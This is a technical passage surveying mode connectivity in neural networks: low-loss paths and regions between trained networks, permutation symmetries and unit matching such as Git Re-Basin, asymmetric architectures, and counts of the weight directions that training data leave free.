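Yao, Zhang and Tian extended the layer-by-layer method to two models that do not sort images into categories in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026). One was a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step. The other was NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions and has 12 transformer blocks for images and six layers for text. For each model, they connected one pair of independently trained networks.

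Both models needed their layers moved in a new order. The diffusion model reduces an image to a coarser form and then builds it up again, with direct connections between corresponding stages. Yao and colleagues therefore moved the outermost stages on both sides first and worked inwards. In NanoCLIP, they alternated between the image and text layers. They also replaced plain gradient descent in the repair step with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and below 0.09 for NanoCLIP. With AutoNEB, it reached 0.17 and 6.69, respectively.

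Neither path fully reaches the second network, because in several layers the distance to it fell to a tenth or less of its starting value but not to zero. For the diffusion model, Yao and colleagues measured the loss on the straight line from the end of the path to the second network. It peaked at 0.038, slightly above the 0.034 they give for the path, so the path and the line together connect the two networks if a loss of about 0.04 is tolerated. They do not describe this check for NanoCLIP, so its path is only known to end near the second network.

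In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 language models with two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the size of each weight's step separately. Muon, a newer one, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the size of its update across directions. The resulting weight matrices differ visibly in their singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. AdamW produces a few unusually large singular values, while Muon's are more concentrated.

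Zhang and colleagues found low-loss paths between GPT-2 models trained with the same optimizer, and also between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, although loss rose substantially along the straight line between the models. When both models were trained with the same optimizer, the networks along the path kept that optimizer's typical pattern of singular values. Between the AdamW and Muon models, the pattern changed gradually. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its published versions have between 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, so these results come from models much smaller than today's leading language models.

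### Low loss on the training data

All these methods search for low loss on the training data, so the networks on a path may do worse on other inputs. In the 2018 experiments, the difference was small. The test loss of Draxler and colleagues' 20-layer ResNets, for example, rose only from 0.36 to 0.38 along the paths. But on Tian and colleagues' ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose in the middle while the training loss stayed low.

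The gap between training and test loss is wider for the diffusion model. Along the new path, its training loss never exceeded 0.04, but its test loss reached 0.15 before falling to about 0.04 at the end. AutoNEB's path, which Yao and colleagues count as a failure, had a peak test loss of 0.18. On test images, the new path is therefore only a little better than the AutoNEB path it was meant to improve on.

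Even if loss on the right data stays low along a path, other important properties of the networks may change. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the diffusion path and compared the images statistically with real photographs. The networks in the middle generally produced worse images than those at the ends, although their training loss was about the same.

Whether two networks are connected depends on the dataset, the loss function and the threshold for low loss. If examples are added to the dataset, every network on the path must also fit them. The networks at the ends may fit the new examples while some in the middle do not, and finding out whether another low-loss path exists then requires a new search.

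### From paths to regions

More than one low-loss path can connect the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues trained two polygonal chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, and the bends ended up 29.6 units apart, while the networks themselves were 50 units apart. Low-loss weight settings therefore extend in more than one direction between the two networks.

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) looked for whole regions of low loss using simplexes, which are line segments, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A simplex contains every weighted average of its corners, so if each corner is a weight setting, four corners can span a three-dimensional region of networks. They found low-loss regions made of several joined simplexes that connect many independently trained networks. Starting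 from one trained network, they needed only a few more passes through the data to find a low-loss simplex. They also showed that averaging the predictions of networks drawn from such regions is more accurate than averaging those of independently trained networks.

This shows that the low-loss region has at least as many dimensions as the simplexes in it, but not how many it has in total, because a k-dimensional simplex needs k + 1 corners, each a full set of weights.

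### Why paths should exist

Counting equations gives one reason to expect low-loss paths. Keeping a network's outputs fixed on m examples, with k output numbers each, imposes mk equations on its n weights. The equations are independent to first order if small changes to the weights can alter any one output without altering the others. If they are, and n is larger than mk, the weight settings near the network's own that satisfy them form a smooth surface of n − mk dimensions. One of Draxler and colleagues' DenseNets has about a million weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten categories, which makes 500,000 equations and leaves about 500,000 dimensions.

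For language models, comparing the number of equations with the number of weights usually doesn't guarantee any freedom in the weights. Each word in the training text adds thousands of output numbers, so the equations far outnumber the weights. Any freedom must come from equations that largely repeat one another.

Even where the count applies, it describes only the area around one network, and the surface may consist of separate pieces. In f = a·b·x with target x, the solution curve ab = 1 has two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a = 0, where the output is zero for every input and the loss is 1.

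Adding a second unit removes this barrier. The function becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the start is a₁ = b₁ = 1 with a₂ = b₂ = 0. Raising a₂ to 1 changes nothing while b₂ is zero. Lowering b₁ to 0 while raising b₂ to 1 at the same rate keeps the sum at 1. Now a₁ has no effect and can move to −1. Then b₁ can fall to −1 as b₂ falls to 0 at the same rate, after which a₂ can return to 0, with the loss at zero throughout.

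Draxler and colleagues consider a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. If it has only two hidden units, they cannot exchange roles without the network misclassifying at least one input on the way, but a third unit can stand in for one of them during the exchange. In Farrugia-Roberts' proof for tanh networks, spare units likewise connect orderings of the hidden units that would otherwise be isolated. Trained networks rarely contain a unit that does nothing, however, so an argument for practical networks has to work with units that are only nearly dispensable.

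Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, built such an argument on dropout stability. Roughly, a network is dropout-stable if one can switch off half of the units in each hidden layer, rescale the outputs of the rest, and raise the loss by no more than a small amount ε. For two networks A and B with one hidden layer, the path goes as follows:

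1. Move A's outgoing weights in a straight line to values that leave half of its units unused.
2. Give the unused units the incoming weights of the half that B needs. The output does not change.
3. Move the outgoing weights in a straight line so that the output comes from B's units instead of A's.
4. Use the units that are now free to put B's units in their original places, restore the other incoming weights, and move the outgoing weights in a straight line to their values in B.

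Whenever the outgoing weights move in a straight line, the incoming weights stay fixed, so each output changes linearly. The squared error and the usual classification loss are convex functions of the outputs, so the loss along such a line never exceeds the higher of its two endpoint values. The loss on the whole path is therefore at most ε above that of the worse network. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with many layers.

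Dropout stability is easy to test by switching off half of a network's units and measuring the loss. Training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, encourages this stability. Draxler and colleagues also point out that many networks can be made considerably smaller before their loss rises much. But a network trained without dropout is not guaranteed to have a small ε, and one with barely enough units for its task will fail the test. Tian and colleagues consider the assumptions of this and related theorems strong, and note that the theorems cover only relatively simple convolutional networks.

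Other theorems assume very wide layers, which ensures that there are spare units. Zhang and colleagues prove one for networks that have a single hidden layer of ReLU units and fit their training data exactly. They build on earlier results about two optimizers. If training with AdamW and weight decay of strength λ converges, no weight ends up larger than 1/λ in absolute value. Muon similarly limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the exact solutions within one optimizer's limit form a connected set.

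For Muon, the answer is yes if the hidden layer has at least 4P units, where P is the number of different sets of training examples that a single unit can be on for. Two units that are on for the same examples, and whose outgoing weights have the same sign, can merge into one. After all such mergers, at most 2P units remain in use, so at least half the layer is free, as in the dropout argument. For AdamW, Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficient width exists and depends on the data and λ.

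No practical network has anywhere near 4P hidden units. The standard formula for the number of regions into which planes through the origin divide a space can give a P of about 5 × 10²¹ for 1,000 examples with ten inputs each, so the theorem would require about 2 × 10²² hidden units. The theorem also assumes an exact fit, which excludes language models. These conditions are sufficient for a low-loss path but not necessary, and the experiments found such paths in networks of ordinary width.

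The experiments suggest that wider networks are easier to connect by low-loss paths. Garipov and colleagues varied the size of the fully connected layers in one network from 300 to 1,000 units, and the wider versions had lower barriers and shorter connecting curves. Draxler and colleagues found that in their simplest convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the average rise in training loss along the path fell from 0.095 with 12 channels to 0.058 with 96. They report a similar trend for depth, but their ResNets on CIFAR-100 do not clearly follow it. The rise was 0.19 with 20 layers and 0.26 with 56.

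Some condition on width is necessary, because Zhang and colleagues also constructed a small network whose zero-loss solutions form separate pieces. In that network, the optimizers AdamW and Muon lead to different pieces, and the loss rises along every path between those pieces.

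## How much of the connectivity exact symmetries explain

Two modes have linear mode connectivity if the loss barrier on the straight line between them is close to zero. Separately trained networks usually lack it, partly because the hidden units of a layer have no fixed order. Two training runs may learn similar units in different positions, and averaging their weights then mixes units with unrelated functions.

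In the seven-weight network introduced earlier, one hidden unit switches on at x = 0 and has an outgoing weight of 1, and the other switches on at x = 2 and has an outgoing weight of −1. If the units trade places, then halfway along the straight line between the old setting and the new one, both units switch on at x = 1 and both outgoing weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Swapping the units back removes this barrier because the two settings then coincide.

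Reordering hidden units can even join solutions that no continuous zero-loss path connects. Suppose a linear network, meaning one without activation functions, multiplies its input by a 2 × 2 matrix W₁ and the result by a 2 × 2 matrix W₂, and the target is the input itself. The loss is zero exactly when W₂W₁ is the identity matrix I. This holds when both matrices are I, and also when both are the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, because swapping twice changes nothing. The determinant of W₁ is 1 in the first solution and −1 in the second, so it passes through zero on every continuous path between them. At that point W₁ discards information that W₂ cannot restore, so the loss is above zero. Exchanging the two hidden units, however, turns one solution into the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such exchanges are enough to connect all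 zero-loss solutions of linear networks with invertible weight matrices and at least two units per hidden layer.

### The conjecture of a single basin

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the order of the units accounts for nearly the whole barrier in ordinary networks too. They proposed that one can reorder the hidden units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. After this reordering, almost all solutions would lie in the same basin, a region of low loss in which the straight lines between solutions also have low loss. The formal conjecture applies only to networks above some unspecified minimum width.

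The conjecture leaves out the rescaling of ReLU units. Entezari and colleagues argue that SGD tends to balance the sizes of the weights, so separate runs end near the same scaling. But training does not favour any particular order of the units.

They first measured how large the barriers are without any reordering, as a rise in training error. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the barrier was 0.02 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For an 18-layer ResNet it was about 0.9 on both, which is the error rate of random guessing. A wide, shallow network on an easy task therefore had almost no barrier for reordering to remove. The barrier grew quickly with depth. In shallow networks, it rose and then fell as units were added, peaking near the width at which a network can just fit its training data. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation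 Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, later found a related pattern in two-layer ReLU networks, where the barrier that remains after reordering falls, rises and falls again as the width grows.

There are too many possible orders to try them all, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly with more than 3,000 trained networks. They compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. The copies satisfy the conjecture by construction. The two kinds of barrier were similar in size across architectures, datasets, widths and depths, as the conjecture predicts. This is weak evidence for deep networks, because their barriers are near the maximum, and two networks with entirely unrelated hidden units would probably reach it as well. Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture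 for wide networks with one hidden layer, but only for random weights before training.

### Matching the units of two networks

A direct test has to find a good order for the units, which is hard because a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gave three methods for reordering the units of a network B to match those of a network A.

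Activation matching runs networks A and B on the training data, records the activations of every hidden unit, and pairs the units in each layer to maximize their total similarity. Suppose A's first unit has a similarity of 0.9 with B's first unit and 0.8 with B's second, while A's second unit has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing the most similar units first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but the crossed pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Standard algorithms find the best pairing exactly and quickly, and each layer can be matched separately.

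Weight matching looks for the order π that minimises the squared distance ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖², without using data. Reordering one layer changes the rows of its incoming weight matrix and the columns of the next one, so the best order for a layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then does the same for another layer, and continues until nothing changes. This takes between seconds and a few minutes.

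The remaining method learns the order with gradient steps that reduce the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It produced the lowest barriers, but the improvement was fairly small and took much more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for widened 20-layer ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues describe this as the first barrier-free straight line between separately trained ResNets. The barrier remained for 20-layer ResNets and VGG-16 networks of ordinary width, and it shrank as the networks became wider. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

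Matching also helped when the two networks were trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one network on 20% of the CIFAR-100 examples from the first fifty categories and 80% of those from the other fifty, and trained the second network on the rest. After weight matching, an average of the two networks had a lower test loss on the combined data than either network, though a network trained on all the data did better still.

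### Barriers that survive matching

If a barrier remains after matching, the search may have missed a better order, or the two networks may differ in more than the order of their units. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. They suspect that narrow networks do differ in more than order. They suggest that the activations of two trained networks may be related by general linear maps, which can mix units as well as reorder them.

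They also constructed low-loss solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight line without a barrier. SGD did not produce these solutions, so they do not contradict the conjecture. But the architecture alone does not guarantee linear mode connectivity, so the training procedure must contribute. In the experiments, the matching methods also failed early in training and succeeded only later.

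The evidence from matching also concerns pairs of networks, while a single basin has to contain all of them. If we reorder networks B and C to match A, there may still be a barrier between the reordered B and C, and removing it may require a different order for C. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) define weak linear connectivity to mean that every pair of networks has a suitable permutation, which may change with the partner. Strong linear connectivity means that each network has one order that connects it to all the others at once. The single-basin conjecture needs the strong form, and they argued that the evidence up to then supported only the weak one.

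They did find that one permutation can work for more than one pair of networks. A single permutation aligned two networks at every stage of their training, and in another experiment a single permutation aligned two networks at successive stages of pruning, which removes weights step by step. When they interpolated among three separate networks, the barriers shrank as the networks got wider. They regard this as the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible under some conditions.

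Width can lower barriers in a way that has nothing to do with matching, however. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks tend towards linear mode connectivity with no reordering at all. As Bürgin and colleagues summarise the explanation, each network's weights in a wide layer largely ignore the directions that the other network uses. Let h_A and h_B be the activations that enter a layer in the two networks, with weight matrices W_A and W_B. If W_A h_B and W_B h_A are both zero, then

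(W_A + W_B)(h_A + h_B) = W_A h_A + W_B h_B

Apart from a scale factor, the averaged layer adds up what the two networks would have computed separately. The merged network then behaves like an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. This can happen even if the two networks have learned entirely different units. A low barrier between very wide networks is therefore poor evidence that they contain the same units in a different order.

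### Transformers need more than reordering

The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of f = a·b·x compute the same function, but no low-loss path joins them. Aligning them requires multiplying both a and b by −1, because the network has only one hidden unit and reordering units therefore changes nothing.

The problem is larger in attention heads, where two runs may learn the same head in forms that differ by an invertible matrix between W_V and W_O. Permuting the heads does not undo this difference. Tran and colleagues note that the transformer matching method in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus et al., 2025) does not account for this freedom inside the heads. They base their own matching algorithm on the full set of exact symmetries they derived for attention.

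With this algorithm, Tran and colleagues found linear mode connectivity in transformers across a range of models and tasks, but its presence and strength depended heavily on how the model encodes word order. Sinusoidal encoding, used in the original transformer, adds a fixed vector to each token before attention. Unlike rotary encoding, it leaves all the symmetries intact. Bürgin and colleagues observe that researchers have aligned both image and language transformers, and that the image models seem easier to align.

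### Networks whose units cannot trade places

If the order of the units were the only obstacle, networks with no permutation symmetry should have linear mode connectivity without any matching. Lim, Putterman and colleagues built such networks in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024). Bürgin and colleagues describe them and several related designs with one formula for the weight matrix that a layer actually uses:

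W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of D multiplies the corresponding entry of W. The matrices F and D belong to the architecture, so all training runs share them. Each run draws new random starting values for W and trains only W.

In the asymmetric networks of Lim and colleagues, D is 0 at some positions and 1 everywhere else, and F holds a constant wherever D is 0. For example, two units with four inputs might have the weights (w₁, 0.7, w₃, w₄) and (w₁, w₂, −1.2, w₄), where the letters stand for trainable numbers. In general, these units cannot be swapped, because each has a trainable weight where the other has a constant. Lim and colleagues proved that permutation symmetry disappears if every unit in a layer has a different, non-empty set of fixed positions. The constants can all be zero, which amounts to deleting a different set of connections for each unit. Ziyin and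 colleagues (2025) proposed a related design, syre, which adds a random constant to every weight and scales each trainable weight slightly differently.

Bürgin and colleagues compared such networks with ordinary ones, using eight pairs of each kind. They trained fully connected networks with 512 units per hidden layer on MNIST, and 20-layer ResNets with eight times the usual width on CIFAR-10. They also tried reordering the asymmetric networks by treating W_eff as the weights of an ordinary network.

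With all fixed weights set to zero, the barrier on the straight line stayed high, although the architecture has no permutation symmetry. Reordering the units lowered it about as much as it does in ordinary networks, so the runs had placed similar units in different positions. With large random constants as fixed weights, the barrier nearly disappeared in the MNIST networks and shrank in the ResNets, without any reordering. In ResNets with the syre design, reordering still lowered the barrier.

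### The cost of a function

Bürgin and colleagues explain these results by asking what each unit can compute on the inputs it receives. Suppose these inputs have d numbers each but all lie in a subspace with only k dimensions, as happens when some pixels can be predicted from others. Let the k columns of a matrix U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace. If a unit has the fixed weights f, the mask d and the trainable weights w, its response to every input in the subspace depends on only k numbers:

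a = Uᵀ(f + d ⊙ w)

A unit with at least k trainable weights can often give these k numbers any values. If every unit in a layer can do this, they can all compute the same functions on the data, so exchanges of units that the architecture forbids become possible again on the data.

The units may still differ in how large their weights must be to compute the same function. Bürgin and colleagues define the realization cost of a function for a unit as the smallest norm ‖w‖ with which that unit can compute it on the data. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, and gradient descent itself also tends to produce them. If exchanging the functions of two units makes the weights much larger, each unit should therefore learn the same function in every run. Bürgin and colleagues call this consistency neuron identifiability ("neuron" is another word for a unit).

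The smallest example has two units and four inputs. Every input vector has the form (s, εs, t, εt), where s and t vary freely and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The first unit has trainable weights only for the first and fourth inputs, and the second unit only for the second and third. The remaining input weights are fixed at zero.

The first unit can read s with a weight of 1. It receives t only through the fourth input, εt, so it needs a weight of 1/ε to read t. The second unit needs a weight of 1 for t and 1/ε for s. The squared weights add up to 2 if the first unit computes s and the second computes t, and to 2/ε² if they swap functions.

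| ε | Squared weights, cheaper assignment | Squared weights after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 | 2 | exchange impossible |

At ε = 1 the units are interchangeable on the data, even though they share no inputs. At ε = 0.1 they can still compute the same functions, but there is a strong reason for training to favor one assignment. The architecture is the same in every row, so the data determine whether the mask gives the units separate roles.

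### Spread-out and concentrated inputs

The relevant property of the data is its coherence. Each input position has a coordinate unit vector, and the coherence is the largest squared length among the projections of these vectors onto the subspace. It ranges from k/d, when every position carries an equal share of the variation, to 1, when some position carries a whole direction by itself. In the example it is 1/(1 + ε²), which rises from ½ to 1 as ε falls from 1 to 0. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the coherence is low, a random mask makes all functions of a given size about equally hard for a unit to implement. In that case, masks alone rarely give the units separate roles.

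To test this, they drew pairs of random numbers (a, b) and copied each number into t of 20 input positions, leaving the rest at zero. They scaled the copies down to keep the size of the inputs the same, which makes the coherence 1/t. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units to compute max(0, a + b). Each incoming weight was trainable with probability 0.15 and otherwise fixed at zero. They compared 50 pairs of networks for each value of t. With high coherence, the networks had linear mode connectivity without reordering. With low coherence, there was a high barrier halfway between them.

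The reason is that with one copy of each number, a unit has access to both with probability 0.15², or about 2%, so only about three of the 128 units can compute anything that depends on both a and b. With ten copies the probability is about 65%, or 83 units, and any of these can take on any role. But more copies also give the network more freedom, because on average about 38 incoming weights have any effect with one copy and 384 with ten. Part of the difference in the barrier may come from this extra freedom rather than from coherence as such.

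Measurements on the MNIST networks add some support for the theory beyond this confounded comparison. Coherence was low in ordinary networks and in those whose fixed weights were set to zero, especially in the later layers. The theory predicts that a mask has little effect when coherence is low, and the barriers in these networks were high.

### Large fixed weights

Nonzero fixed weights give each unit a starting function, which it computes when its trainable weights are zero. Let vᵢ = Uᵀfᵢ be the k numbers that describe this function for unit i. If the mask makes all directions equally costly, the squared cost of a function aᵢ is proportional to ‖aᵢ − vᵢ‖². Exchanging the functions of units i and j then raises the total squared cost in proportion to

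2(aᵢ − aⱼ)·(vᵢ − vⱼ)

When the fixed weights are much larger than the trained changes, each aᵢ stays close to vᵢ, and the increase is roughly 2‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖². Exchanging two units therefore causes a larger increase when their starting functions differ more.

When many units share a space of few dimensions, their starting functions lie close together. Bürgin and colleagues derive that the smallest distance between any two of m random starting functions in k dimensions shrinks roughly as m^(−2/k). For 64 units, this factor is 0.016 if k = 2, 0.35 if k = 8 and 0.77 if k = 32. Low-dimensional data should therefore allow many exchanges of units that raise the loss only slightly, even with large fixed weights.

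They tested this on artificial data with five classes and 128 numbers per example, which varied in only k dimensions. They trained asymmetric networks with 64 units and large fixed weights, and compared the training accuracy halfway between two networks with the average accuracy of the two. The accuracy halfway was lower by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 points for k = 8 and 6.1 points for k = 32. These averages come from only two pairs of networks for each k, but they follow the predicted order. So do the estimates of how much larger the weights would have to be if two units were exchanged. The estimated increase was small for many pairs of units at k = 2 and for none at k = 32. With fixed weights of zero, many estimates were close to zero and some were negative, which means that exchanging the two units would have allowed smaller weights. In those cases, training had not found the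 assignment of units that needs the smallest weights.

Activation matching gives another check on whether units keep their roles. If they do, leaving the units in their original order should score nearly as well as the best reordering. It did in the MNIST networks and the ResNets once the fixed weights were large enough. Deleting more connections while keeping the fixed weights at zero did not bring the two scores close together.

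Large fixed weights may also succeed for another reason. Two runs that share F have much of their weights in common, so they cannot end far apart relative to the size of those weights. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the trained part of each unit is small compared with the fixed part, a ReLU layer's outputs change almost linearly along the line between two runs. This directly favours a low barrier, but keeping the trained part small also restricts learning. A network with one hidden layer then cannot closely approximate certain functions as simple as a single ReLU unit, unless its number of units or its outgoing weights grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Low barriers between such networks may therefore be weak evidence about networks that are free to learn their own features.

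In image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, deleting connections again made almost no difference to the barrier. Fixed weights of moderate size raised the accuracy of the network halfway between two trained ones, but it remained well below the accuracy of the trained networks themselves. Larger fixed weights made the transformers harder to train. Bürgin and colleagues suggest that the symmetries inside attention heads, which their masks were not designed to remove, may account for some of the remaining barrier.

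### The freedom left after alignment

Exact symmetries explain much of why the loss is high along the straight line between two trained networks, but not why it is low once their units are matched. If two networks differed only by a permutation of their units, perfect matching would make their weights identical, and there would be no line between them. The matched MNIST networks of Ainsworth and colleagues computed different functions, since the average of the two had a lower test loss than either. Exact symmetries connect only networks that compute the same function, so the low loss along the line between these two must come from what the training data and the loss leave undetermined.

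The asymmetric networks whose fixed weights are set to zero also point to the same kind of freedom. Their units have no exact permutation symmetry, but separate runs distribute similar functions among them differently, and reordering the units still helps connect the runs.

Neither test measures how large this freedom is. A straight line covers only one direction out of millions, and finding no barrier along it does not show how many other directions are equally flat.

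## How data leave directions free inside a network

Free directions are easier to count one layer at a time. A change to a layer's weights does not affect the network's outputs on the training data if it leaves the layer's own outputs unchanged, or if later layers do not respond to the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three patterns that make such changes possible: the activations entering a layer are linearly dependent over the data, the gradients passed back to it are linearly dependent, or several ReLU units switch on for the same data points. They derive the consequences for fully connected networks and do not expect the list to be complete.

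### Activations that span few dimensions

A layer receives a vector h of d activations and computes m totals z = Wh, one per unit, before applying the activation function. (A bias is the weight on an extra activation that always equals 1.) Adding a matrix Δ to W changes the totals by Δh, so the network's outputs on the training data stay the same if Δh = 0 for every example.

Each row of Δ contains the changes to one unit's incoming weights. For Δh to be zero, every row must be perpendicular to all the activation vectors that occur on the data. If these vectors span k dimensions, each of the m rows can still vary in d − k directions, so the layer has m(d − k) free directions. The two-pixel function from earlier is the smallest case, with m = 1, d = 2 and k = 1.

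A layer with 512 inputs and 512 units has 262,144 weights. If the activations entering it span 100 dimensions, 512 × 412 = 210,944 directions in its weights are free, or about 80%. Changing the weights along these directions by any amount leaves the layer's outputs on the data, and so the inputs to later layers, exactly the same. The free directions of different layers therefore add up.

### Gradients that span few dimensions

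The other 51,200 directions do change the totals on some examples, but the network's output may not respond. For one output number f, let g be the list of its slopes with respect to the m totals. Training computes these slopes from the output backwards, hence the phrase "gradients passed back". A small change Δ shifts f on an example by about

gᵀΔh

If the network has several outputs, each has its own g. Suppose the gradients for all examples and outputs span r dimensions. Let the columns of R be r perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients, and let the columns of U be k such vectors that span the activations. Then g = Rb and h = Uc for some shorter vectors b and c, and the shift becomes bᵀ(RᵀΔU)c. The change Δ matters only through the r × k matrix RᵀΔU, so to leading order at most k·r directions affect the output on the data. With k = r = 100, that is 10,000 of the 262,144 directions.

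| | 100 directions that the activations span | 412 directions that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 directions that the gradients span | 10,000, which may matter | 41,200, free at any size |
| 412 directions that they do not | 41,200, free to leading order | 169,744, free at any size |

The true number can be below k·r if particular activations always occur together with particular gradients. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two units is trained on only two examples. In one, h and g are both (1, 0), and in the other both are (0, 1). Then k and r are both 2, so k·r is 4, but only two of the four weights matter. The weight from the first input to the second unit has no effect to leading order, because the output does not respond to that unit whenever that input is active.

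The gradient count holds only for small moves because the gradients depend on the weights. Suppose a layer computes z = wx, the rest of the network squares z, and w is currently 0. The slope of z² is 2z, which is zero on every example, so r = 0 and w is free by this count, but moving w to t changes the output by t²x². If the average of x⁴ is 1, the behavioural loss is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 1 at t = 1. If everything after the layer were linear, the gradients would stay the same as the layer's weights changed, and this freedom would be exact too.

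Data can leave many directions of a matrix free even when the matrix doesn't have low rank. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) gives an example with matrices that translate a language model's intermediate activations into a form its fixed output layer can use. In GPT-2 Small, the unrestricted matrix differed from the identity by a matrix of nearly full rank, and the best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of that difference's squared size. Cutting the trained matrix to rank 64 raised its prediction error by 54%, but a matrix trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the unrestricted one's. The two matrices differ substantially but give similar predictions, because they only need to match on activations that occur, and only in ways that affect the model's output.

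### ReLU units that switch on together

Suppose s hidden ReLU units, with incoming weights W_s and outgoing weights V_s, are on for exactly the same examples. They contribute V_sW_sh to the next layer when on and nothing when off. On the data, only the product V_sW_s matters, so one can replace W_s with CW_s and V_s with V_sC⁻¹ for an invertible matrix C. This is the same cancellation as in an attention head's value and output matrices, except that here it depends on the data.

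The new units must still switch on for the same examples as the old ones. They do if C has no negative entries. For each example, the old totals are either all positive or all not positive, so multiplying them by positive numbers or zero and adding the results gives a new total of the same sign. Some negative entries are also possible if they are too small to switch any unit on or off. Within these limits, the change leaves the network's outputs on the training data exactly the same.

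The seven-weight network, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2), gives an example. If every training input is either below 0 or above 2, both units are on for the same examples. One can then replace the unit that computes x − 2 with one that computes the sum of the two old totals, 2x − 2, and adjust the outgoing weights to get

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2)

Like the original, this function is 0 for every negative input and 2 for every input above 2. But at x = 1 it gives 2, and the original gives 1.

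The matrix C has s² entries, so ten such units have 100 free directions. Ten of these are the ordinary rescalings of single units, which work on every input, and the other 90 exist only because of the data. Some may overlap with the directions that low-dimensional activations leave free, so Bushnaq and colleagues count only q² directions, where q is the number of dimensions that the units' totals span over the data. If all the units in a layer switch on together, the layer is linear on the data, and the weight matrices on either side of it act as a single matrix.

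A similar freedom arises in transformers when two heads in one layer attend to the tokens identically throughout the data. Their value vectors can then be mixed, and the output matrices can undo the mixing. For heads of size 64, this adds 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions to the 4,096 that each head already has. No sign condition applies, because the mixing does not change where the heads attend.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exactly synchronized units to be common in real networks. But two units that differ on only a few examples are still nearly interchangeable, and the behavioural loss from mixing them grows with the average squared difference between them.

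### Choosing a cutoff

Real activations, like the noisy pixels in the earlier example, almost always vary at least slightly in every direction. Once there are enough examples, a strict count therefore almost always gives k = d and no free directions. A useful count has to ignore directions in which the activations vary very little.

The tolerance ε gives one way to decide whether a direction counts as unused. Let s now be the root-mean-square size of the activations along some direction. If the output changes one for one with a unit's total, moving that unit's weights by t in this direction raises the behavioural loss by t²s². At ε = 0.01, t can reach 0.1/s, which is 0.1 for s = 1 and 10 for s = 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest counting a direction as unused if s is below √ε, which means that the weights can move by at least 1. Each unused direction lowers the effective parameter count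 by m. The √ε threshold does not depend on the size of the weights. Weights in a layer with 512 inputs often start at around 0.05, so even a move of 0.1 can be twice the size of a typical weight.

Most researchers who measure the rank of activations use a summary of the singular values, and few start from a tolerance on the outputs. The singular values are proportional to the root-mean-square sizes s along the activations' principal directions. Different summaries can give very different numbers. The table applies several to the same invented case of 100 directions, ten with a singular value of 1 and ninety with a singular value of 0.1.

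| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 100 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the sum of squares | 90 |
| Effective rank, using the singular values | 57 |
| Effective rank, using their squares | 16 |
| Participation ratio: (sum of squares)² ÷ sum of fourth powers | 12 |
| Stable rank: sum of squares ÷ largest square | 11 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the sum of squares | 10 |

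The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the singular values, or their squares, divided by their sum. It equals the number of directions when all are equally strong and falls as a few dominate. Bürgin and colleagues used the 90% criterion to estimate how difficult it would be for two units to exchange functions.

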